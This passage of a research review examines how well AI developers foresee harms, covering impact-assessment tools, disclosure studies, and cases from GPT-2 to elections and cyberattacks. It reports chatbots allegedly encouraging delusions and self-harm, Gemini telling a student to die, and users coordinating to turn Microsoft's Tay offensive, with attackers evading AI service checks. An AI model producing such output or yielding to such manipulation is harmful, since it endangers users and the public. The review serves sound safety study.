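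Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. As Tech Policy Press reported in October in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say in their complaints that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

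When a company is accused of wrongly calling its product safe, one question is what it knew or should have expected. A dated list of harms could help either side, because it might show that OpenAI took a danger seriously and built a safeguard, or that it knew of the danger and released the product anyway.

### Thorough reviews and box-ticking

This gives companies a reason to write less down, and the Dutch security specialists Verreydt and colleagues interviewed already feared that compulsory analysis would lead teams to do the minimum. The Product Liability Directive partly counters this incentive. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, but the company can't disclose documents it never wrote.

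The best evidence for box-ticking comes from a single technology organisation. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; "RAI" stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and talking to staff there. The organisation had templates, training and step-by-step instructions, but its developers largely ignored the assessment templates. One data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template. Another team completed its assessments afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied.

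One developer told the researchers that she would use the templates only if someone made her. Her remark supports arguments both for and against a legal duty, which would get the form filled in but might not make her think about it. Nahar et al. warn against generalising from one organisation, although they had heard similar accounts from colleagues elsewhere. Some critics also doubt that the burden is worth it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly gave the EU more time.

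There is also evidence that legal duties can change what companies do. In 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks as the Digital Services Act requires. The European Commission opened an investigation over concerns about addiction, particularly among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later agreed to withdraw them from the EU permanently. Microsoft staff analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting the company's standard, and the company now publishes summaries of its training data to comply with laws in California and the EU.

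The TikTok case is the stronger example, because a feature that worried regulators disappeared. But the regulator acted after the launch, so the case shows that enforcement can work and gives little evidence about whether a compulsory assessment would have found the problem. Microsoft's changes show that laws affect its rules and paperwork, though the company has an interest in making those changes look good. Neither example shows that a team working under a legal duty lists more of the harms that matter.

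A rule's effect probably depends on what a company must do to comply. A team can satisfy a duty to produce a document by filling it in after the product is finished, as one did in Nahar and colleagues' study. The new ban on intimate images is harder to satisfy this way because the safeguards have to work. New York's cyber agency met its security standards but lacked basic protections until its staff analysed the threats themselves.

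The AI Act's timetable could allow a better test. For eight months from December 2027, Article 9 will bind developers of hiring tools but not yet developers of AI in medical devices. Researchers could collect reviews from both groups before and during that period, have experts score the harms listed in them, and see whether the hiring tools' reviews improve more. The comparison would be imperfect, since many developers will prepare early and medical devices already have their own safety rules.

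## Do tools built for AI teams help them foresee more harms?

Developers often skip impact assessment templates or complete them after the product is finished, so researchers have built tools that do some of the work. Many use a language model to draft an initial list of harms. Such a tool could lead a team to list more harms, list better ones, or change its product. Most evaluations don't measure whether the product changed, because counting harms is much easier than following a team through to release.

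### How the tools work

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes two tools that use a language model to generate possible harms or uses. AHA! pairs each group of people that a system affects with each way the system can fail, and the model writes a short example of harm for each pair. For a pharmacy's chatbot, one pair might be elderly patients and a wrong branch address, and the model might describe a man who crosses town for his heart tablets, finds nothing there and misses a dose. ExploreGen generates possible uses of an AI technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, so a team can see early on which uses the law might restrict.

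Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024, *FARSIGHT*) built Farsight, a tool that adds real cases. It is for people who make draft AI products by writing prompts, the plain-language instructions that tell a language model what to do. Before building it, the team interviewed ten such people at Google. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing a prompt.

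Each time someone runs a prompt, Farsight converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this embedding with those of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, and a warning symbol shows how many reports are similar. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with those reports and with uses and harms that a language model suggested. In the full version, the user can also open a tree that branches from the product to its uses, from each use to the groups of people it affects, and from each group to possible harms. The user can edit or delete any branch and have the model write new ones.

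The warning depends on similarity to past news, so the tool might miss a new kind of dangerous product or give a strong warning about a harmless one whose subject has been widely reported.

RiskLens, Tang and colleagues' own tool, also searches past incidents, but it compares what products are like as well as how people describe them. It draws on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, classifies every product and incident by eight attributes, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. RiskLens then scores each incident's relevance to the product:

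score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident match on attribute i and 0 if they don't, and s is the similarity of their descriptions. The weights β and the constant b come from training on 40,000 product–incident pairs, and the function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A match on the type of technology counts most (β = 1.18) and a match on how people interact with the product counts least (0.49). RiskLens shows the user the five highest-scoring incidents, along with generated scenarios and suggested safeguards. For a digital wallet, it retrieved an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations.

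Nahar and colleagues wanted to reach developers who think responsible AI doesn't concern them. One data scientist they asked about possible harms immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". They suspected that developers had grown used to news about biased hiring and policing, and had concluded that only products of that kind do harm.

One tool writes "sticky stories", short accounts of a surprising and severe harm that a developer's own product might cause. In one, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system gives low priority to an accessible lift because only one employee, David, uses it, and the lift eventually breaks down with him inside. The tool produces these stories by combining kinds of harm with groups of people, including groups a developer might overlook. It then rewrites the results to make them more surprising and concrete,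 and selects the two most severe.

In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) offer a tool for an earlier stage, when a team is still deciding what to build. They studied 774 cases of AI use, of which 261 involved harm and the rest were industry case studies and widely used applications. From these they derived seven three-by-three grids. The main grid compares the performance a model needs for a product to be useful and safe with the performance it is likely to achieve. Others cover the cost of errors, differences in performance between groups of people, and how hard errors are to notice and fix.

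One of their examples is a model that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. An error could break up a family or leave a child in danger, so the model had to be excellent, but the county's records were too patchy for that. A later programme, Hello Baby, used similar records to offer help to parents of newborns. An error might lead to an unnecessary offer of help, and families the model missed could still get basic services, so moderate performance was enough. The grids do not cover deliberate misuse.

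In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) write short scenarios in which an AI system is biased in a particular way, then ask people which harms they would expect for someone in a given role, such as a patient or the system's developer. The answers fill a table with a row for each role and a column for each type of bias.

The evaluations of these tools measured different things:

| Tool | More harms listed | Better harms listed | Product changed |
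|---|---|---|---|
| Farsight | Number of harms | Ratings of likelihood and severity | Not measured |
| Sticky stories | Number of harms | Variety of harms | Participants' own reports |
| RiskLens | Not measured | Relevance of incidents, users' ratings of their own plans | Not measured |
| AI Mismatches | Not measured | The designers' own analysis of six known systems | Not measured |
| ECHO | Not measured | Not measured (it recorded which harms people expected) | Not measured |

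Wang and colleagues report that the team that built AHA! evaluated it by interviewing responsible AI researchers, who probably need such a tool less than most developers do.

### Do developers list more harms?

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees in three groups of 14. Everyone first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to study a program that detects toxic text. One group used the full version of Farsight, another used a reduced version without the tree, and the third used a written guide that combined Microsoft's harms modelling with Shelby and colleagues' classification of harms. Finally, everyone spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

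People who had used the full version listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first. The average rose by 3.00 with the reduced version and fell by 0.14 with the guide. Wang and colleagues describe the full version as more effective on every measure, but these figures provide no evidence that the tree helped people think of more harms afterwards. Three of the guide's users listed fewer harms in the last task, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide had tired them out, which may help explain its poor result.

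In a further comparison, 28 of the participants used both the guide and one version of Farsight. They listed about four more harms with Farsight than with the guide, but they could select harms that the language model had written, so the count partly reflects the model's output. Who thought of a harm may not matter to a company, but the unaided lists are better evidence of whether its staff would notice problems when the tool isn't open.

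Farsight also changed what people considered first when looking for harms. Before using it, most of them began with technical faults, such as an inaccurate summary. Afterwards, more of them began with who might use the product and for what. One participant said they thought more about "people who were actually using the product and getting affected". Participants did the last task straight after the training, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

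Everyone in the Farsight study had volunteered, which could make the tool look better than it is. Nahar and colleagues argue that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to sign up for such studies, and that earlier evaluations did not control for participants' motivation. Farsight's testers were not experts, rating their knowledge of responsible AI at 2.55 out of 5 on average, but they may still have been keen to learn about it.

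To find less willing participants, Nahar and colleagues advertised the study as being about evaluating machine learning in general. They used a questionnaire to screen out people with a strong interest in responsible AI from the 291 responses. They analysed results from 29 people, who each answered two fairness questions from Microsoft's assessment template for a project of their own. Participants answered one question without stories. For the other, some read sticky stories and the rest read ordinary ones that a language model had written from a single simple prompt.

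| Group | Minutes spent, without and then with stories | Harms listed, without and then with stories | New categories of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 7.5, then 8.3 | 1.46, then 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Sticky stories | 5.4, then 16.6 | 1.31, then 2.31 | 1.38 |

Participants always did the task without stories first, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the change within each group. This matters less for the comparison between sticky and ordinary stories, because both groups read their stories during the second task. The extra time may reflect careful thought, or it may reflect more reading, because participants could ask for more stories. One person spent 31 minutes working through five of them. Even with sticky stories, participants listed only two or three harms on average.

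Five of the 29 participants were committed to responsible AI despite the screening. Nearly all of them thought carefully about whichever stories they read, and the kind of story made little difference to the harms they found. If every participant had been like them, the ordinary stories might have looked good enough. These results fit the argument about volunteers, but five people are too few to confirm it.

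### Are the extra harms worth having?

To check whether longer lists just contained more padding, Wang and colleagues had seven people with experience in responsible AI rate the 989 harms that participants had listed. Three of them rated each harm for likelihood and severity, without knowing which tool the participant had used. The average ratings did not change significantly with any of the tools.

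If Farsight's users listed more harms and the averages stayed the same, they would have found a larger number of serious harms. For example, if half the harms are serious each time, a team whose list grows from four to six has found three serious harms instead of two.

The raters hardly agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and its three raters scored the likelihood 1, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 4. With ratings this inconsistent, Farsight could have made the lists noticeably better or worse without this showing in the averages. Four of the seven raters also co-wrote the study. Wang and colleagues suggest that future raters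 include people the products would affect.

Sticky stories increased the variety of harms that participants listed, which is useful because a team can easily list the same problem several times in different words. But Nahar and colleagues did not have anyone rate whether these harms were realistic. Their software selects stories for surprise and severity, which makes them less likely to be relevant to the product. In a separate check, mostly by a language model, 89% of sticky stories were relevant, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. Dramatic stories might also draw a team's attention to freak accidents and away from duller but far more likely harms.

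Which harms people see as important also depends on whose position they consider. Tantalaki and colleagues asked ChatGPT and 251 students at two European universities to pick up to two harms for each scenario. The students mostly expected a biased diagnostic system to damage patients' health and a biased hiring system to deprive applicants of opportunities. In one hiring scenario, an employer used the system in a way its developers had not intended. Of the people who considered the developer's position, 56% chose a loss of control, while 53% of those who considered the company's position chose lost opportunities, such as missing a good candidate.

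A team that lists harms from a single point of view could therefore miss some that are obvious from another. The evidence is only suggestive, because Tantalaki and colleagues did not test the differences between roles or between fields statistically. Their tests compared types of bias within each role and used a lenient threshold (p < 0.10). The students also chose from a fixed list, so they couldn't add kinds of harm that weren't on it.

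The main test of RiskLens was whether it retrieved relevant incidents. Tang and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that ranks incidents only by how similar their descriptions are. GPT-4o rated RiskLens's choice higher in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). But they had trained RiskLens on GPT-4o's relevance ratings, so this result partly shows that it had learned to imitate GPT-4o. One of the researchers also judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is some reassurance.

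Tang and colleagues then had 21 people, mainly graduate students and researchers, draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks and revise it after using RiskLens. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities they were asked about, including completeness and rigour. The study had no comparison group, and no outsider rated the plans. People who spend an hour or two revising a plan will probably think it has improved, whatever tool they use.

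The participants' criticisms may be more useful than their ratings. One pointed out that an incident involving data used without consent might not apply to a company that already has its users' consent. Tang and colleagues added 13 attributes in response to such comments, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. GPT-4o then chose RiskLens in 91% of comparisons, but the researchers had also changed the judging criteria, so the new attributes may not explain the increase.

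Saxena and colleagues tried their grids on three pairs of existing systems, including the two from Allegheny County. They already knew which systems had caused trouble, so hindsight could have influenced where they placed each one. A team with a new idea would have to estimate how well its model will perform. The grids are supposed to catch overconfidence about performance, but an overconfident team could easily put its product in a safe square.

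### Changing the product

Some of Farsight's users thought of safeguards without being asked. For the program that detects toxic text, they suggested having a person review its decisions and letting users appeal when it removed their posts. Others found the experience discouraging. One felt anxious about misuses they could do little to stop, and another worried that people have a limited "empathy quota" that a long list of harms might use up. Wang and colleagues later added links to safety guidance for users who export their lists, but they did not study whether anyone changed a product.

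Nahar and colleagues came closest to measuring this. Two months after the study, they asked 25 participants by email what they had done since, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, checking labels more strictly and rewriting a product's terms and conditions. None of the three who had read ordinary stories reported a specific change.

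These replies are encouraging, but nobody checked them, and people who had changed something had more reason to answer. The study was designed with unusual care to avoid relying on enthusiasts, but its most important result may still depend on them.

Allegheny County moved to a safer kind of product only after its first system had drawn heavy criticism. Saxena and colleagues argue that their grids would have exposed the problem before anyone built that system. To test this claim, researchers would need to give the grids to teams still choosing between ideas and see whether those teams choose differently from teams without the grids.

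### Checking the lists against later harms

The evaluations of Farsight, sticky stories, RiskLens, AI Mismatches and ECHO did not compare any list of expected harms with the harms that later occurred. In one test, Tang and colleagues trained RiskLens on products and incidents from before November 2024 and tried it on 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o judged whether the old incidents seemed relevant to the new products, and it preferred RiskLens's choice of incident for 128 products, or 85%. This shows that the method still works on newer products, but nobody checked whether those products went on to cause similar harms.

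Researchers could run such a check by having teams list the harms they expect from products about to launch, with some teams using a tool and some not. They would store the lists unread, wait a year or two, and count how many of the reported harms each team had foreseen, much as Allmendinger and colleagues did with companies' disclosures to investors. Using products already on the market would be quicker, but a language model might list their failures only because its training data described them.

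## How do the harms that were predicted compare with those that occurred?

Product teams rarely publish their lists of expected harms, so researchers have compared other documents with recorded incidents. The largest comparison uses warnings to investors, and another uses the notes that developers publish with their models. A few well-known predictions are specific enough to check individually.

### Warnings to investors

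Companies registered with the US securities regulator must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability if they mislead. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. A language model sorted the filings and incidents into the 24 types of risk, and its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of both. The comparison covers the 1,901 incidents for which a company that had provided or deployed the AI system filed both before and after the event.

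In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet had not disclosed that type of risk and did not add it to its next filing.

Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand for 45% of incidents, added it afterwards for another 5%, and did not disclose it for the remaining half.

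Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which a system breaks, makes errors or comes under attack, but for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power. Counting only disclosures made before the incident, the figures were 62% and 1%. Differences between companies explain only part of this gap. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, the filings in force before the incidents covered 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society.

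A company may have foreseen a harm that it didn't warn investors about. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72. Amazon's engineers may well have known that a system could injure a worker, but one injury matters little to an investor in such a large company. Investors have even less reason to care about harms to society, which rarely give any one person a claim against the company. The 2% figure is therefore better evidence of which harms cost companies money than of which harms they can foresee.

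Matching predictions to harms can also give too much credit to vague warnings. Microsoft warned in January 2023 that "AI algorithms may be flawed", and this was counted as a warning that its Bing chatbot would make things up in long conversations. Tesla gave a fairly specific warning in February 2021, when it told investors that it expected its cars to be involved in further fatal accidents. A Model X on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, then crashed into five police officers.

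In a sample of 94 incidents where companies had disclosed the harm both before and after the event, one of the two coders judged that only 46 of the warnings described the harm for the same kind of system. If that ratio holds for every incident disclosed both before and after, companies specifically warned of only about 22% of all the incidents beforehand.

The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This may be only because companies now list more risks. The share of companies disclosing any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Only 6% of the new disclosures came within a year of a similar incident at the same company, so few companies seem to have been learning from their own incidents.

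A company that copied out all 24 types of risk would have perfect recall by this measure. Its precision could be very low, but the measure would not show this, because Allmendinger and colleagues started from incidents and did not count warnings about harms that never occurred.

The sample also underrepresents malicious use, which accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 in the sample. This is partly because the records often don't name the company whose system a criminal used. OpenAI is missing from the sample because it was not registered with the regulator, although it is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

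### Warnings on model cards

Developers who share AI models on the website Hugging Face can attach a model card, a document that describes the model and its limitations. They are closer to the technology than the lawyers who write for investors, and they have less reason to leave out harms to others. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the cards with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

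Most developers had written nothing about risk. Of 461,181 cards online in July 2024, 64,116 had a section on risks, but in 52,983 of those the developer had not filled in the details required by the template. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any risks in that section. Many developers had copied the text from another card.

Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort the 37,401 risks on those cards, and the incidents, into seven categories.

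| Type of harm | Share of risks on model cards | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest shortfall is in malicious use, where most incidents involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. In one, criminals used deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. The closest warning that Rao and colleagues discuss came from the developer of a video-generating model, who noted on its model card that it "outputs realistic faces". The note is accurate but could apply to almost any misuse of a fake person.

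Academic researchers' predictions came closer to the harms that occurred. Malicious use made up 17% of the risks in a large collection of their work. Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18%, but they account for only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues don't consider this a mistake, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. More of the harms that the researchers predicted may therefore appear later.

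The percentages don't measure how many incidents anyone foresaw. A developer who lists ten kinds of bias and one kind of fraud has foreseen both problems, but fraud makes up only 9% of the list. The two columns also describe different things. In one early incident, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, which few people sharing a language model would have reason to mention. Rao and colleagues also compared the cards as a whole with the incidents as a whole, so they did not check whether any particular warning came before the harm.

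Still, the shortfall in malicious use is large. Developers seem to be giving malicious use more attention, as its share of the risks on model cards was about four times as high in 2024 as in 2022.

### GPT-2: an early warning

Percentages also show little about why a prediction failed. The harm may occur only with a later product, or on a different scale than predicted. If it never occurs, precautions may have prevented it.

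OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. Some AI researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others considered it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

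OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse on websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes three groups of possible attackers: people with little skill, programmers who could build something like a spam bot, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments.

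Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of the outside partners that tested GPT-2, trained versions of it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, so at least some of the predicted harm was technically possible.

Solaiman and colleagues found some people on the forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but almost nobody acting on it. Those people showed little understanding of the technology, and such discussions had become less common by May. The researchers think that press coverage of OpenAI's announcement had prompted the interest, in which case the warning briefly drew attention to the misuse it was meant to prevent. When OpenAI published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" (OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*).

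The delay is unlikely to explain this. In August, OpenAI had published a version about half the size of the full model, and had said that misuse of it might change the plan for the final release (OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019)). People in a Cornell University survey rated text from this version almost as credible as text from the full model (6.72 and 6.91 out of 10). Other organisations had released larger language models by November. If OpenAI's caution had been the only thing preventing widespread fake news, some of it should have appeared by then.

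A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to save a spammer much work. Solaiman and colleagues note that it was still difficult to get a language model to produce convincing messages consistently without a lot of human supervision.

This reasoning applies mainly to the first two groups of attackers. OpenAI admitted it could not see what skilled and secretive groups were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Government propagandists could have used GPT-2 without leaving a trace on a public forum.

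OpenAI has since written that it treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power (OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*). Its warning was probably wrong about GPT-2 but early about language models in general, since people did use the next model, GPT-3, for spam.

### GPT-3: the wrong priorities

From June 2020, OpenAI let selected developers use GPT-3 over the internet but kept the model on its own computers, so the company could monitor their use and cut off their access. By March 2022, it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing the model.

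OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content and, with its programming model Codex, for malicious software. But according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". Its two examples are spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

OpenAI had listed spam as a possible harm in 2019, so its mistake was to underestimate it. Racist role-play is closer to a harm that the company failed to anticipate. The 2019 list included abusive posts on social media, but someone role-playing with a chatbot may never post anything. OpenAI acknowledges both kinds of error, but it doesn't say which misuses it had failed to anticipate and which were just more common than it had expected.

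One of OpenAI's early safeguards also rested on a wrong guess about how misuse would work. In past propaganda campaigns, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company limited the length of GPT-3's answers. It later tested longer texts in a pilot study and found that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. It came to believe that short posts, which can make misleading content seem popular, might be the greater danger.

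Precautions could explain a low level of political misuse here much better than they could with GPT-2. OpenAI started with a small group of users, reviewed what they planned to build and limited how much text they could produce. Someone planning a propaganda campaign might have failed the review or never applied.

The evidence that other kinds of misuse were common is stronger than the evidence that political misuse was rare. OpenAI had designed its monitoring around the harms it expected, which should have made other kinds easier to miss, and it still found many cases of other misuse. But it published no breakdown of the cases, so outsiders can't tell whether political misuse was rare or just less common than the company had feared.

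### Elections: a real harm on a smaller scale

Many people expected AI to disrupt the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term risk facing the world and warned that AI was amplifying it. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence, quotes an earlier prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

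The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, checks these fears against 78 known uses of AI in the 2024 elections worldwide, collected by the magazine WIRED. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive. In California, for example, a candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters.

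The other 39 cases were deceptive, and four were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making each of the 39 fakes without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. In the best-known case, voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary election. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message. The US communications regulator fined the man responsible $6 million.

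Fakes made without AI were far more common than AI-made ones. People slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris to make her sound drunk or unwell, and cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. In the US election, a group that teaches news literacy found seven times as many fakes made without AI as with it.

A list of 78 cases is certainly incomplete, and a similar list by another organisation has 133. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* accepts that the worst predictions did not come true, but argues that there is too little data to draw firm conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were assessing their own forecast. The comparison with cheap fakes is still useful, because a list that misses many AI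 fakes probably misses many cheap fakes too. But AI fakes may be harder to recognise, which would make them seem rarer than they are.

Precautions may have reduced the number of AI fakes. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), political consultants, influencers and others who make AI content worry about lawsuits and their reputations, so they tend to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote a candidate instead of attacking one. Social media companies also made commitments on election safety in 2024.

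But these precautions cannot easily explain why AI had so little visible effect on voters. Anyone determined to deceive voters could have paid a few hundred dollars for a fake made without AI, and many people did. Blocking AI fakes would mostly have changed how these people made their fakes.

A better explanation is that people's votes are very hard to change by any means. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments on campaigning in US general elections, which estimated an average effect of zero on voters' choices. In a later experiment, campaigners showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. Those who predicted disaster noticed that AI made false content cheaper to produce, but gave less thought to whether anyone would see or believe it.

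Future systems could persuade people through conversation, unlike adverts. In several experiments, talking with a language model significantly changed people's opinions, for example by weakening their belief in conspiracy theories. But researchers had paid those people to take part, and a campaign would find it much harder to get undecided voters to argue with a chatbot.

The prediction was therefore right about the kind of harm but wrong about its scale in 2024. Harm on the predicted scale could still come later. In April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* described a growing problem in the US campaign, where most state laws on political deepfakes required people only to disclose that they had used AI. But an increase in deepfakes doesn't mean that they changed more votes.

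AI fakes may do more harm through fraud than by swaying elections. In Rao and colleagues' data, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of all incidents, about twice the share for disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence combined. Scammers can also profit from fooling only a few people, which is rarely enough to decide an election.

### Cyberattacks: a warning that came true

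OpenAI was already worried about AI-written phishing in 2019, and later about malicious software. Official warnings became much more urgent in 2026. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warned that AI would transform both cyberattacks and the defences against them within months.

On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months. As Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, officials pointed to the surge in security flaws that software companies were finding and fixing. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

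Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks by people using AI agents.

The June warning looks right about both the harm and its timing. Horne's warning is weaker as a forecast because, by the NCSC's own account, the rise had begun two months before he gave it. It is still uncertain whether attacks will reach an unprecedented level.

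The NCSC also seems to have been right about how AI would help attackers. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it expected AI to make attackers faster and more efficient and to let them attack on a larger scale, without changing their aims. In November it reported that the attackers had gained no new abilities and were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, but were working faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

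But the agency that reported "a marked rise" gave no figure, and it had also issued the warning. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that a trend can be fairly reliable even when many incidents go unreported, as long as the share that people report stays about the same. A public alert could easily change that share. After June, attacked companies were probably more likely to check whether the attacker had used AI and to tell the authorities.

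Safeguards may help explain why the rise did not come sooner. The NCSC says the attackers are using software designed for red teaming, together with either cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access. Both routes help them avoid the checks on official AI services, which suggests that those checks had been stopping some people. But attackers might have chosen the same tools because they were cheap and had become good enough. To separate the two explanations, investigators would need to know how many attackers had first tried an official service and been refused.

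The NCSC has made further predictions that it is too early to judge. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* covers the period to 2028, and its *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure, such as power and water, within two years. The deadlines make these predictions easier to check than a general warning to investors, but someone should decide now what will count as an AI-powered attack.

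## Why did some harms get past review?

Comparing predicted harms with recorded ones shows which kinds developers tend to miss, but not what happened inside a company before a particular release. The best evidence of that comes from regulators, lawsuits, and accounts companies published after something went wrong.

A harm can get past review because nobody thought of it, because people knew about it but never tested for it, because they saw a warning sign and released the product anyway, or because they relied on a safeguard that was too weak. These failures need different remedies. A workshop with better prompts might help a team that never thought of a harm, but not one that had discussed it for months and then launched.

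### Tay and the attack Microsoft overlooked

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to sound like a good-natured young American woman. Within hours, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks, and then began producing its own. Microsoft took it offline.

Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote two days after the launch of the chatbot Tay that the company had built filters, tried Tay out on varied groups of users and stress-tested it. Microsoft also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot that about 40 million people were using in China. Lee said the company had planned for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked one specific attack, in which a group of users exploited a vulnerability in Tay. A spokesperson told eWeek that the cause was "a coordinated effort by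 some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

Microsoft must have expected that someone would try to get offensive language out of Tay, since it built filters, but it apparently did not expect a crowd to work together to do so. User studies were unlikely to reveal that risk, because people who volunteer for a company's study usually cooperate with the company.

A misuse case might have been better at anticipating the abuse of Tay. Sindre and Opdahl pointed out that attackers can often use a system's normal functions, and one of Tay's was echoing what people wrote to it. An analyst using McDermott and Fox's attacker profiles could have described a bored crowd with little skill, plenty of time and an audience. But Microsoft would still have needed a test that imitated such a crowd, and filters that could cope with it.

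Lee treated the problem as one of foresight, writing in the post that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could "better anticipate malicious intent" (quoted in The Loop's *Learning from Tay's introduction*, 2016). He did not explain the vulnerability, so outsiders can't judge how hard it would have been to find.

### GPT-4o and a warning without a number

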